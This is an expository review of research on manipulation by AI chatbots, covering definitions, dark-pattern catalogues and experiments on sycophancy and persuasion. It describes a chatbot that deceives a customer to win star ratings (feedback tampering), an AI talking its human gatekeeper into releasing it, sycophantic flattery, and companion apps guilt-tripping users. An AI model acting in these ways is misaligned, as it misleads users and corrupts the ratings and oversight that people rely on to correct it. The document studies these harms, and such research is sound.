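AI safety researchers started from a more dramatic scenario, in which developers isolate a very capable AI system so that it can only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, and it persuades the gatekeeper to let it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make this scenario known. Kenton and colleagues describe their own version, in which a language model convinces a human to give it unrestricted internet access or control of physical machinery, and cite a 2012 paper Bostrom co-wrote and a 2002 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

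They also describe a less obvious danger, which they call feedback tampering. If developers train a model on people's approval, it may learn to influence those people to get more of it. Ruth's five stars are an everyday example. The chatbot influenced the person whose judgement was supposed to keep it useful, even though it gained no freedom.

Their definition of manipulation has three parts. A person registers something from the model, she responds in a way that benefits the model, and she does so because the model bypassed her deliberation, gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured her by attaching a downside to refusal. "Benefit" here means a better score on whatever training rewards. Ruth's case fits this definition because she read the line, acquired a false belief and gave five stars. It also fits their definition of deception, which they adapted from research on animal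 signals, because she responded as would be appropriate if two tents were left, which was false, and her response raised the chatbot's score.

Neither definition requires intent, because Kenton and colleagues think it is difficult to attribute intent to existing AI systems and perhaps to future ones. The benefit clause partly takes the place of intent by separating systematic behaviour, which training has encouraged, from mistakes. If the chatbot had said "only two left" because of a typing error in the stock database, Ruth would have had the same false belief and bought the same tent, but the effect on her would have played no part in causing the error.

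The relevant benefit in this definition also differs from the one in research on dark patterns. For Narayanan and colleagues it is the shop's sale, while for Kenton and colleagues it is the chatbot's star rating. If Ruth had bought the tent but given one star because she was annoyed at being hurried, the shop would have gained and the chatbot's score would have fallen. Her purchase would still fit the older definition but not the newer one.

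Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition is very broad, covering shocking pictures on cigarette packets and perhaps jokes that rely on a moment's false belief. They accept this because someone concerned with safety would rather include harmless cases than miss a harmful one. Klenk thinks the definition is too broad. If "manipulation" covers hidden influence, trickery and pressure alike, a company that promises to design against it has not said what it will do, since a disclaimer may counter hidden influence but not pressure. He also doubts that software could recognise manipulation from wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and "Only two left" is just as ambiguous to someone who doesn't know the actual stock.

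### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues do not offer a definition of their own. They analyse manipulation along four dimensions and explain how one might measure each.

A causal influence diagram can help identify a system's incentives. It shows the system's decisions, the features of the world they affect and the score that training maximises, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path leads from its decisions through that thing to the score. For the camping shop, one path runs from the reply to Ruth's belief about the stock, then to her pleasure at having been quick, and then to her star rating. Another runs through the quality of the advice, which is the path the shop intended. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the diagram, and this is often unclear. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody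 had applied the method to language models.

A system may have an incentive but never act on it, for instance because it has had too little training. Carroll and colleagues therefore require more than an incentive for intent. A system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not mean this definition to imply anything about consciousness or to excuse the designers. One of the stricter accounts they discuss requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will bring the result about, and benefits from the result. The chatbot meets the first and last conditions, since it could have said something else and the stars are good for it. Whether it foresees the result depends on its internal workings, which outsiders cannot inspect and its developers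 may not understand.

It may be more practical to test behaviour by varying how people react and checking whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence over them. If a customer says she never believes stock notices and the chatbot brings up the terrible weather forecast for the weekend instead, that looks like planning. If it keeps repeating "only two left", even to someone who has asked about opening hours, that looks more like a habit.

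Covertness, the third dimension, is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed any hidden influence, but people misunderstand the systems they use, and the question itself may prompt them to say they did. For harm, Carroll and colleagues consider testing whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. This raises the same baseline problem as before. Without the chatbot's line, Ruth might have read an accurate web page, met a pushy human assistant, or gone to a shop with a worse tent, and each comparison gives a different answer. The choice of baseline can be politically contentious for recommender systems, which change people's tastes over months, because people's views would have shifted in some direction anyway.

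Each dimension poses problems for a definition of manipulation. Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient. A definition that omits intent could count a single reply that a system tries at random during training, if the reply happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Yet there is no agreed way to measure intent. Ruth's chatbot had the incentive and was largely covert, but its intent is unknown, and whether it harmed her depends on the price elsewhere.

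### Harm in the process and in the outcome

A year later, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a large group mostly from Google DeepMind, avoided the question of intent by basing their definition on what an output is likely to do. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's decision-making as a result. Susser and Kenton are both co-authors. The paper quotes Susser's earlier definition, which includes the word "intentionally", but omits the word from its own.

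The chatbot's line easily meets the definition. It misrepresents the stock, plays on people's eagerness for scarce things, and is likely to make them decide in a hurry. It would meet the definition even if Ruth had laughed and closed the window, because the definition concerns an output's likely effect on people.

The distinction between process harm and outcome harm comes from El-Sayed and colleagues. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when a chatbot gives someone sound arguments for a healthier diet and she develops an eating disorder. The paper concentrates on process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad, and developers can examine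 a model's outputs without first tracing their effects on people.

The paper divides the process into six groups of mechanisms that developers can examine: trust and rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as threats or fearmongering, and changes to how choices appear, such as misleading comparisons. Not all of these are bad in themselves. Personalisation, for example, can mean giving someone the reasons most relevant to her. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because the same conversation often contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames clients about their bodies. Similarly, the chatbot might have told Ruth the truth about the tent's weight and waterproofing before it brought up the stock.

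Akbulut and colleagues, who built their 2026 experiments on this framework, include the word "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation. Read literally, that definition again excludes the chatbot's behavior. But their measurements don't depend on intent. They count manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, so the line about the tent could count as a cue whether or not it was deliberate.

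### Manipulation without a manipulator

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman want the definition of manipulation to include intent because it separates systems that manipulate systematically from those that do so by chance. Requiring intent also reflects how people ordinarily think about manipulation. In a well-known account, the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to trick someone into a belief, desire or emotion that breaks the norms for such states. A fraudster who writes to a mother in her child's name fits Noggle's account well.

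If the system has no intentions, perhaps people can supply them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources: the designer's intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions, and foreseeable effects. This extends Fogg's idea that a computer inherits its intent from people. The shop's designers wanted good ratings, the product exists to sell camping gear, and Ruth wanted a tent. None of these is an intention to mislead her. Only foreseeable effects remain, but failing to foresee an effect is careless rather than intentional, and counting it as intent leaves the word with little meaning.

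Manipulation without intent predates chatbots, since repeated testing of web pages can also produce tricks that nobody planned. Klenk points out that Noggle's account misses such cases, because a shopkeeper who lets software publish the best-selling version of a page does not mean to trick anybody. Klenk instead defines manipulation by indifference. On this definition, influence is manipulative if it is aimed at an effect and the aim of showing people good reasons does not explain its form. The fraudster, the shopkeeper and the camping shop all qualify, since each uses a message because it works.

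Klenk's definition also handles a version of the case that the others handle badly. Suppose that, by coincidence, the warehouse really does have two tents left. The line is now true, so Ruth has no false belief and no reason to complain about the stock, but the chatbot would have told her the same thing if there were 340. Definitions based on deception no longer apply, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition applies only if the line exploits a bias. Klenk's still applies, because the stock never affected the message. That seems right, since the chatbot is an unreliable source about the stock even when its message happens to be true.

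But the indifference criterion may be too broad. Developers train most chatbots on people's ratings, so in some sense every reply from such a model is worded as it is because similar replies scored well. If raters reward good reasons, training selects for them, and it would be odd to call the resulting replies manipulative. Applying the criterion should therefore also involve asking whether replies would still have scored well if the raters had known the facts. Ruth is unlikely to have given five stars if she had known about the other 338 tents.

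A definition based on training incentives has the opposite problem. Another chatbot, trained without star ratings, might say "only two left" because the text it learned from was full of sales copy. Customers would have the same experience, but their reactions never affected the model's score, so Kenton and colleagues' benefit clause would classify this as an error rather than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues recognised this difficulty and argued that one has to examine the whole training set-up, including the data as well as the objective. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers both chatbots because it depends on the likely effects of the outputs.

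Requiring an intending agent seems a mistake if the purpose is to find and prevent manipulation. It would exempt the shop as long as nobody read the logs, which would reward the shop for not reading them. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and how severely. Incentives are most useful for predicting what the chatbot will do. If an engineer deletes the phrase "only two left" but leaves the training unchanged, the chatbot may well learn to say that the sale ends tonight.

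### Developers' thresholds

AI companies need a definition to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to require extra precautions. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation depends on what a model can do and how severe the resulting harm could be, not on intent or how often the model manipulates anyone in normal use. A model that manipulates only when told to could still cross the threshold, because a malicious user can tell it to. Ruth's chatbot is far below the threshold because it has only one manipulative tactic and only a tent is at stake.

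No ethical experiment can directly test a threshold of severe harm, because researchers may not inflict such harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues, whose methods underlie the manipulation results that the company published with Gemini 3 Pro, instead measure small changes in belief and behaviour as an indicator of the larger risk. They also take small harms seriously because these may add up across a society. A threshold of severe harm could miss a model that costs ten million people £30 each, unless whoever applies it adds up the losses.

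In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to DeepMind's document. It left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One defence of this decision is that persuasion is too ordinary and gradual to have a point at which it becomes catastrophic. The drawback is that persuasive ability alone no longer triggers the framework's precautions.

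According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and the Act's prohibition applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. They argue that tests before release need to include process harm, because at that stage developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour, but the outcomes have not happened yet.

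### Customers and overseers

These definitions reflect two different worries. Research on dark patterns is mainly about companies that exploit their customers. The interface does what the company wants, or at least what profits it, and the remedy is to restrain the company. AI safety researchers worry about a system that escapes the control of the people responsible for it, including the company, as in the gatekeeper story, where the developer is the victim.

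The two worries also call for different evidence. The harm from a false stock notice adds up over many customers. The notice may fail with nineteen out of twenty of them and still be worth using, so the relevant measure is its average effect. The AI system in the story has to persuade only one gatekeeper to let it out, whichever is most gullible or most tired. An experiment that finds a small average effect is therefore somewhat reassuring to a consumer regulator, but much less so to someone guarding a dangerous system.

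The camping shop example shows that a single sentence can give cause for both. Ruth is a customer, but her star ratings also make her one of the chatbot's overseers. The line exploited her as a customer and left her unable to oversee the chatbot properly. It also misled the shop's managers, who see the ratings rise and conclude that the advice is getting better. A fine would give them a reason to investigate, but they still wouldn't know where to look. Kenton and colleagues suggest having someone outside the conversation evaluate what the model says. In this case, a rater with the stock list would have marked the line down.

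## Catalogues of manipulative design, from web pages to chatbots

Researchers catalogue manipulative designs by collecting examples, labelling what each does to the user (known as coding), sorting them into groups and naming the groups. Some researchers take their labels from an older list, and others develop labels as they read. The choice matters for chatbots, because researchers who start with a list of web-page tricks will mostly find those same tricks.

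### Brignull's list

*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an early version of Brignull's list with 11 types. Four concern shopping: costs hidden until the last step of the checkout, items the shop sneaks into the basket, free trials that turn into paid subscriptions without warning ("forced continuity"), and shops that make prices hard to compare. A "roach motel" is a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, is tricking people into sharing more about themselves than they meant to. In "friend spam", a service writes to a user's contacts in her name. The remaining types are misdirection, trick questions, advertisements disguised as other content, and bait and switch, in which the user sets out to do one thing and something else happens.

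The list of dark patterns grew slowly. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) record in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* that "confirmshaming", which shames people for declining an offer, became the twelfth type in 2018, and that an update in 2023 brought the total to 16.

The list's names are memorable, but they refer to different kinds of things. "Sneak into basket" applies only to shops, "misdirection" can happen anywhere, and "roach motel" describes the situation a user ends up in more than the method of getting her there. In their 2018 paper, Gray and colleagues objected that the list mixes context, strategy and outcome, which makes its types hard to compare.

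### Five strategies

Two researchers, one with a background in user-experience design and one in computer science, spent two months searching the web for examples that other people had posted as dark patterns. They searched first for the term itself, then for words such as "evil" and "manipulative" combined with "design" or "interface", to find examples posted without that label. They collected 118 examples: 45 from social media, 40 from designers' blogs, 19 from news outlets, 10 from their own use of products and four from Brignull's site.

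They first coded these examples with Brignull's types. Most of them fitted, but the types overlapped, so the team coded the whole collection again with labels of their own. This produced five strategies:

- Nagging repeatedly interrupts people with something other than what they came to do. Instagram asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK", so nobody could refuse for good.
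- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that people give up. Customers of Stamps.com had to telephone during business hours to close an account, and the site mentioned this only among its frequently asked questions.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user. SportsDirect.com added an unwanted item to the basket, and customers had to leave the checkout to remove it.
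- Interface interference gives some options an advantage over others. On delish.com, people who didn't want a newsletter had to click "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight".
- Forced action makes people do one thing before they can do another. When an update was waiting, Windows 10 would not let users shut down or restart without installing it.

The strategies apply to more products than Brignull's types do, but one design can still fall under two strategies. To unsubscribe from a Salesforce newsletter, people had to accept a privacy statement that allowed the company to sell their information. Gray and colleagues cite this as both sneaking, because people who skip the small print won't know what they have agreed to, and forced action, because people can't leave the mailing list without agreeing.

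They also describe the strategies as possible motives of designers, but they collected finished designs, which don't prove what the designers intended. Whoever wrote the line on the microwave-dinner button may have wanted to raise a smile rather than shame anyone. Several strategies resemble the persuasive tools in Fogg's book. Forced action is close to his fixed sequences of steps ("tunneling"), and conditioning can turn into nagging. The paper concludes that designers were already using many of Fogg's techniques for bad ends.

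### Merging the lists

Other researchers soon made lists for games, shops, privacy settings and social media. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counts 69 types in eight academic works. Regulators also wrote lists and sometimes renamed patterns that researchers already knew, which made it hard to connect a rule with the research behind it.

For their 2024 ontology, Gray and colleagues merged Brignull's list with four academic and five regulatory ones. They found 245 patterns in late 2022, and 262 after adding the latest changes to Brignull's site and to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines. They traced where each pattern had first appeared, grouped those that meant the same or nearly the same, and wrote definitions in a common form. Each author reviewed every type alone before the four discussed it, and they ended up with 64 types.

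Their ontology, or structured vocabulary, has three levels. High-level patterns are general strategies, low-level patterns are specific enough to spot on a screen, and meso-level patterns lie between them. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) explains that the upper two levels do not depend on context or technology, whereas the lowest does. For example, a settings menu that shares users' data by default is a case of "bad defaults", which falls under interface interference. A researcher can search websites for the menu, and a law can prohibit the strategy without listing every menu.

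The definition also changed. In 2018, a dark pattern meant designers using their knowledge of human behaviour against the user's interests. The 2024 definition covers design choices that impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions, whatever the designer intended, so it can apply to systems that produce text no designer wrote.

Researchers also dispute the name "dark patterns". According to *Theorizing Deception* (2024), many now prefer "deceptive design", because it is more accurate and because "dark" also describes skin. Gray and colleagues kept the old term, arguing that no other covers deception, manipulation and coercion together.

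### Voice assistants

Voice assistants worked without a screen before chatbots became common. They can obstruct users through the order and timing of what they say. Suppose a man wants to cancel a weekly vegetable box. On a website, the company could print the cancellation link in small grey type. A voice assistant can read out two discounts and an offer to pause deliveries before it mentions cancelling, so he has to listen to all of it and remember the choices. It can also use a disappointed tone of voice.

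*Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann's 2026 review of 28 studies, describes work by Alberts and colleagues on interfaces that behave socially. People complained of agents that played on their emotions, were pushy, mothered them or turned passive-aggressive. Lists of web-page tricks barely covered mothering. Earlier conversational agents mostly followed rules or scripts, so an investigator with access to the script could read every line, whereas a generative chatbot composes its replies during the conversation.

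### Incidents, old lists and relationships

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, intentional or emergent, that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. They wanted realistic scenarios to study how users react, and say they did not aim for a complete taxonomy.

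They began with candidate subcategories from earlier research. One, "interaction padding", was based on obstruction on web pages and means needlessly long answers and too many follow-up questions. Others came from research on language models, including two from DarkBench. They then went through 482 incidents involving chatbots or language models in two public databases. When incidents didn't fit, they added, merged or redefined subcategories, but accepted a new one only if several incidents from different sources had the same structure. Six of the final eleven subcategories came from these incidents. One is simulated authority, which covers chatbots that presented themselves as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials.

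The eleven subcategories form five categories, according to what they affect:

- Padding, excessive flattery and simulated intimacy affect how long and how often people use the chatbot.
- Sycophantic agreement and ideological steering affect what they believe.
- Unprompted personal questions and profiling through conversation affect their privacy.
- Brand favouritism and simulated authority affect their decisions.
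- Opaque training data and opaque reasoning make answers hard to check.

Shi and colleagues match each subcategory with an older pattern. Some matches are close, such as that of simulated authority with the false identities that researchers had already found in games. Others are strained, such as those of flattery, sycophancy and simulated intimacy with confirmshaming. All four use emotion to guide judgement, but a button that insults people otherwise has little in common with a companion chatbot that expresses affection for them.

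In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, published a much longer list of 37 patterns in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) worked mainly from existing catalogues, collecting named patterns from research on many technologies. They kept the ones relevant to chatbots, worked out how each might appear there, looked for examples in current products and grouped the results. Their summary table has only 33 rows, so the total is 37 only if four rows that join two names are each counted twice.

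The patterns cover five areas, starting with data and memory. When a tester asked Meta's chatbot to keep a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although employees of such companies may read the logs. Under misleading information, the report criticises a ChatGPT message that suggests taking a break but has a large black button reading "Keep chatting" and only a faint line of text, "This was helpful", for leaving. The engagement patterns include the companion app Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days. Under false social connection, the companion app Cute AI offers departing users the options "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. Under monetisation, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user had to pay to open.

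Several of these, including the streaks and the black button, are ordinary screen patterns that don't depend on a language model. Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns have not changed because the incentives behind them have not changed, although some are now harder to spot. In her example, a suggested next step after every answer replaces infinite scroll.

A smaller catalogue, *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts from simulated friendship and romance. It covers designs that exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships, to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. The evidence comes from three studies: interviews and diaries from people who say they are in a romantic relationship with an AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and one researcher's exploratory conversations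 with characters on Character.AI.

One catalogue of manipulative design in companion chatbots lists seven patterns: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement. One user's companion would say "Don't abandon me" during a cheerful chat. The user could ask the app for a different reply but felt bad about it, as if erasing what the companion had said. Another user found that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, after which the app charged to continue.

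For each pattern, Hiniker and colleagues identify the social tendency it exploits and how a company could profit. The paid arguments are a good example because a user actually encountered the charge. In other cases the profit is speculative, as with an imagined advertisement for a premium companion who shares her darkest secrets. One case of gaslighting doesn't obviously profit anyone. A user said he wanted an Uzi, and the Character.AI persona replied that it was surprised nobody had given him one yet. This is alarming, but it looks more like a model agreeing too readily than a design that serves the product.

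### Six patterns on screen and in conversation

The table pairs six patterns with the nearest thing a chatbot does.

| Pattern | On a screen | In conversation | What is lost in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Stamps.com customers must telephone during business hours to close an account. | Long answers and repeated questions delay the user. | The barrier. A user can ignore the questions, unless the chat is the only place to cancel. |
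| Shaming the user for declining | A button makes people say they will have a microwave dinner. | A companion implies that a user who says goodbye is neglecting it. | The fixed wording, and often the target. The button attacks self-image, while the companion appeals to sympathy. |
| Sneaking | A shop adds an item to the basket. | A chatbot favours a brand without disclosing why. | The proof. The basket contains the item, but a recommendation doesn't reveal whether anyone paid for it. |
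| Nagging | Instagram keeps asking about notifications. | A chatbot ends answer after answer with an offer of more. | The interruption. The offer comes after the answer, and the user may want it. |
| Privacy Zuckering | Small print allows a company to sell users' data. | A chatbot asked about furniture wants room measurements and a budget. | The obvious excess. The details may really improve the advice. |
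| Sycophancy | There is no close counterpart. | A chatbot endorses a user's mistaken belief. | The blocked choice. Nothing stands between the user and what she wants. |

Obstruction is harder to measure consistently in a chat than on a website. If the company's chatbot asks the man with the vegetable box why he is leaving, that is ordinary courtesy. But if it goes on to ask whether the delivery day was the problem, whether he has tried the smaller box and whether he would like a recipe, then by the fifth question it is obstructing him, even though any one of the questions would be unobjectionable by itself. Different auditors can count the clicks it takes to cancel on a website and get the same number, but the number of messages in a chat depends on the customer, and a blunter man who types "cancel now" may need only one.

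Shaming carries over to chatbots more easily, because it already relied on words. Joshi and colleagues separate two forms of it. A message can make people feel bad about themselves, as the microwave-dinner button does, or it can make them feel responsible for the chatbot's simulated distress. The second form was rare on web pages, because few people worry about upsetting a web page.

Sneaking is harder to detect in a chatbot's answer than on a web page. A customer who finds socks in his online basket that he did not choose knows that the shop added them. If a chatbot recommends one brand of running shoe, he cannot tell whether the maker paid for the mention or the brand was simply common in the training text. Shi and colleagues allow for both causes. The buyer may end up with the same shoes either way, but disclosure would help only in the first case, because in the second there is no payment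 to disclose.

Sycophancy is the pattern that is really new. Most screen patterns put an obstacle in the user's way that she would remove if she could, whereas a flattering chatbot tells her something she is glad to hear. One woman interviewed by Hiniker and colleagues told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. It replied that giving up meant taking responsibility for herself, and she now considers backing down "a really smart thing to do". A researcher can judge a pre-ticked box without knowing anything about the customer, but whether this reply was manipulation depends on whether it was right about her, which a researcher cannot find out from the transcript.

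### Possible, common and harmful

Joshi and colleagues call the impacts they discuss hypothetical. They also describe their sample conversations as indicative, because a chatbot may answer differently in another session or after an update. They had no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and nobody had yet observed a chatbot that makes people pay to keep what they already have, such as its memory of them. It is reasonable to warn about both patterns, but the summary table presents them in the same form as Replika's streaks, which anyone can see by opening the app. Readers who see only the table cannot tell which patterns have been observed and which are predicted.

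The collections can't show how common a pattern is either. The 118 examples from 2018 are mostly designs that someone disliked enough to post, and the 482 incidents are ones that someone reported. Influence that nobody notices goes unreported, so a pattern's absence from a catalogue is weak evidence that it is rare. To estimate prevalence, researchers need to sample products or conversations by a rule that doesn't depend on complaints.

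The starting material also determines which patterns a catalogue will contain. Joshi and colleagues asked which patterns from earlier research apply to chatbots, and their table has no entry for picking fights with users or turning them against their parents. Hiniker and colleagues found both of these patterns by reading transcripts and talking to users. But transcripts don't show settings menus, and their seven patterns include nothing like bad defaults or accounts that users cannot delete. Anyone examining a chatbot product needs both kinds of list.

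### How far the label stretches

In 2018, Gray and colleagues complained that designers used "dark patterns" as an umbrella term for many different ethical problems. The chatbot catalogues have broadened the term further. Joshi and colleagues include hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot confidently presents as fact, and Shi and colleagues include undisclosed training data. The longer list also includes "safety blackmail", defined as asking for unnecessary information when someone is under pressure. The example given does not seem to involve blackmail, since ChatGPT offered to interpret the user's own laboratory report and advised leaving out the name and ID number.

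If "dark pattern" means anything bad that a chatbot produces, the term adds nothing to "bad" and groups problems that need different remedies. A company can reduce hallucinations by making its model more accurate, but users would still not know who paid for a recommendation.

Both teams defend a broad definition by pointing to the effect on the user. Shi and colleagues focus on observable effects because outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone intended a model's behaviour, and the behaviour steers the user either way. Joshi and colleagues add that the patterns differ between platforms, so companies' choices matter even when no person wrote the manipulative sentence.

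That is a good answer to anyone who insists on intent, but a less convincing reason to include every hallucination, because steering people means moving them in some direction. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle misinforms its user without steering her. But if it keeps inventing faults in its owner's competitors, it does steer her, whether an employee or the training process is responsible.

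*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) offers a narrower test that preserves this difference. A design is a dark pattern if it lacks functions that people can expect from the standard version, and if this benefits the designer or owner to the user's detriment. Sneaking counts as a dark pattern because an online basket should contain only what the customer put there. The wrong date also departs from what people expect of a reference work, but it isn't a dark pattern because it benefits nobody.

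It is unclear whether sycophancy meets the test. It may well benefit the company, and one user told ChatGPT, with some irritation, that it was seducing her into resubscribing. But the test also requires a standard version for comparison, and conversation doesn't have one. Someone who wants encouragement the night before an exam and someone who wants to know whether to put her savings into a café expect different things from the same chatbot.

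## Experiments on people

To find out whether flattery by a chatbot changes what people think or do, researchers randomly assign people to a group that is flattered or one that is not. If the groups are large, they should be much alike in every other way, so a later difference between them is probably due to the flattery. A catalogue of manipulative designs cannot show such an effect. Psychologists had long studied human persuaders this way, and in the 1990s Fogg did the same with a computer.

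### Flattery in 1997 and 2026

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a shared task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their work, but they still reported a better mood than people who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the session and the computer. Sincere praise had much the same effect.

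The experiment had 41 people in three groups, enough to reveal a large effect of praise but not to establish that sincere and insincere praise work equally well. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. They did not test flattery from a person, so this conclusion rests on a comparison with earlier psychological research. The results were also self-reports, and when Fogg wrote about persuasive computers a year later, he wanted researchers to rely less on these.

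Mishra, who had tested people's reactions to feedback from computers in 2006, warned in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024) that chatbots designed to agree with people and praise them would make honest criticism harder to come by. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March, provides evidence for part of this worry. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful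 actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

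People who read sycophantic replies about imagined quarrels rated themselves more in the right than the other group did, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by about 1.5 and 1.0 points. For real conflicts the gaps shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. These smaller figures are the better guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

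People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many called the model "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had merely repeated their own view. A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores to detect sycophancy would therefore miss it.

In one of the experiments, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the advice and the other half that an AI had, though the texts were the same. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label had no significant effect on how far the advice swayed them. A warm, informal style made no significant difference to their judgments either. This resembles Fogg and Nass's result from 1997, but their participants knew the praise was empty, while those in 2026 knew at most that the advice came from a machine.

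The 1997 experiment has one advantage over its successor because it included a group that received generic feedback. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because they found that readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. Suppose a man rates himself 5 out of 7 for being in the right after a flattering chat, and would have given himself 4 after a critical one. He might also have said 5 without any chat. In that case flattery had no effect on his view, but criticism would have improved it. The word "decreases" in the paper's title is therefore accurate only in comparison with a chatbot that disagrees with its users.

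But a missed improvement can also be a loss. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, an interviewee named Perry argues that the "social friction" of asking real people for advice is unpleasant but teaches us how to get on with others. If someone asks a chatbot instead of a frank friend, the right comparison for the chatbot's answer is the criticism the friend would have given.

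### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the effects of screen designs experimentally, as Fogg and Nass had tested those of flattery, but on a much larger scale. They told a representative sample of American consumers that enrolment in an identity-theft protection plan was automatic, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it. One group faced no dark patterns, another mild ones and the third aggressive ones. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained this at the end.

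People shown mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as the control group, and those shown aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. For example, if 10 in every 100 customers would keep the plan when declining it was easy, mild dark patterns would raise that number to more than 20, and aggressive ones to nearly 40.

The aggressive designs made people angry. The University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz teaches, calls the mild versions "insidious" because they brought in many extra subscribers with less anger and backlash. Shi and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, add that less educated people were more susceptible to the subtle designs, although every group was vulnerable. A company that counted only this month's sales would choose the aggressive version, but one that also cared about its reputation might prefer the mild one, which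 its customers are less likely to report. Sycophancy goes further than the mild designs, because it increases people's trust in the product.

Opponents of regulation reply that consumers who care enough will protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues examine whether this is true of designs that get people to give up personal information in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* The identity-theft experiment cannot settle the question, because some of the people who stayed enrolled may not have cared much either way. A suitable experiment would ask half the participants to keep as much of their data private as they could. It would then randomly show all participants a cookie banner on which refusing is either as easy as accepting or several screens away. If the harder banner still led more of the people trying to protect their data to consent, motivation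 would not be enough.

The identity-theft experiment also made a plan harder to decline without giving anyone a better reason to want it. The researchers can therefore attribute the increase in people who stayed enrolled to the obstacle, and not to customers being persuaded of the plan's merits. Most chatbot experiments don't rule out persuasion on the merits in this way.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

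Akbulut and colleagues tested a conversational agent on far more people than either flattery experiment did. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). The 10,101 participants came from websites where people do small tasks for pay, and about two thirds of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro.

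Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants were then randomly assigned to three conditions, with about a third in each. In the first, which the paper calls explicit steering, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In non-explicit steering, the prompt also gave the model a covert goal, but it did not mention manipulation and told the model not to deceive participants or invent facts. The remaining third read information cards instead of talking to a model.

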